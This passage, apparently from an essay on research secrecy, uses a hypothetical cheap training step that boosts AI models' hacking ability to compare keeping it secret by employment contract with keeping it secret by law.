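It might matter who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the action would affect, and say Ellsberg might have won such a vote. People can't vote on a secret without hearing it, but they can vote on the rule that governs it. If each country sets its own rule, the same problem arises between countries. When twenty governments decide separately whether to publish a method, the most permissive one decides for the other nineteen. Biologists avoided something like this in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference the next year settled on guidelines. AI companies would find such an agreement harder because, unlike most of those biologists, they have products to sell.

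### One cheap training change

Suppose a researcher at an American AI company discovers that a short extra step at the end of training makes a model three times as likely to break into a well-defended network. The step costs $20,000, works on models anyone can download, and takes one sentence to explain. Her nondisclosure agreement covers it. In a different version, Congress has passed a law that lets an agency order anyone in the country to keep such methods secret, subject to review by a panel of judges and engineers.

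| Question | Under the contract | Under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed? | The researcher and her company | American voters, through Congress; neither she nor people abroad agreed directly |
| Who can leave? | She can resign but must stay silent; a rival that finds the step independently owes no silence | Nobody in the country can escape an order by changing jobs; laboratories abroad are outside it |
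| Who can check? | People the company invites, and any regulator with a right to the records | The panel and the relevant committees of Congress |
| Who can overrule? | Managers can lift the secrecy at will; a judge can refuse to enforce it | The panel can cancel the order, and Congress can repeal the law |

If the company and the agency are both honest, either her employment contract or the law is enough to justify her silence about the sentence itself. The law protects the public better because it also stops a competitor from posting the sentence and a manager from later publishing it for prestige. Either way, people who run networks should hear that attacks will soon become cheaper. The warning has to be vague, because a capable reader might work out the rest if it mentioned a small change at the end of training.

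Even if the company mainly wants to stay ahead of its competitors, the sentence is just as dangerous, and she still shouldn't publish it. But she has much less reason to trust her managers' judgement about the warning or about how long the secrecy must last. Their use of the step would be evidence of their motives. If they use it to train their next product while telling nobody that hacking has become cheaper, they benefit while everyone else bears the risk, and she has good reason to go to a regulator. If they leave the step out of their products and privately help other laboratories guard against it, she has much less reason to suspect them, although doing so also preserves their lead.

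The law depends more on honesty inside the agency. Suppose its officials tell the panel that they are protecting hospitals, but they are really using the step to break into foreign networks and have delayed repairs at home. Voters agreed to a law for preventing harm, not for this, and the panel's approval counts for little because officials misled it. A badly motivated company may then be less dangerous than the agency, since other companies can still find the step and warn people, whereas the agency can silence them all. The law regains much of its advantage if the panel can repeat the tests and question the spies.

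The more severe the harm, the stronger the case for keeping the recipe secret by law, but also for sharing the warning. If the step only helps thieves break into online shops, the losses are limited and insurable. The contract is probably enough, and threatening every researcher in the country with prison would be hard to justify. If the step lets a small group shut down hospitals in thirty countries, a promise that one company can waive is too weak, and the case for a law becomes strong. People in those countries would also have a much stronger claim to a warning, and to having someone outside the United States examine the evidence.

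Either kind of secrecy might be short-lived. If ten other laboratories each have a one in ten chance of finding and publishing the step within a year, there is a 65% chance it will be public by then. The hospitals would need most of that year to strengthen their networks, so a warning in the eleventh month would be nearly useless.
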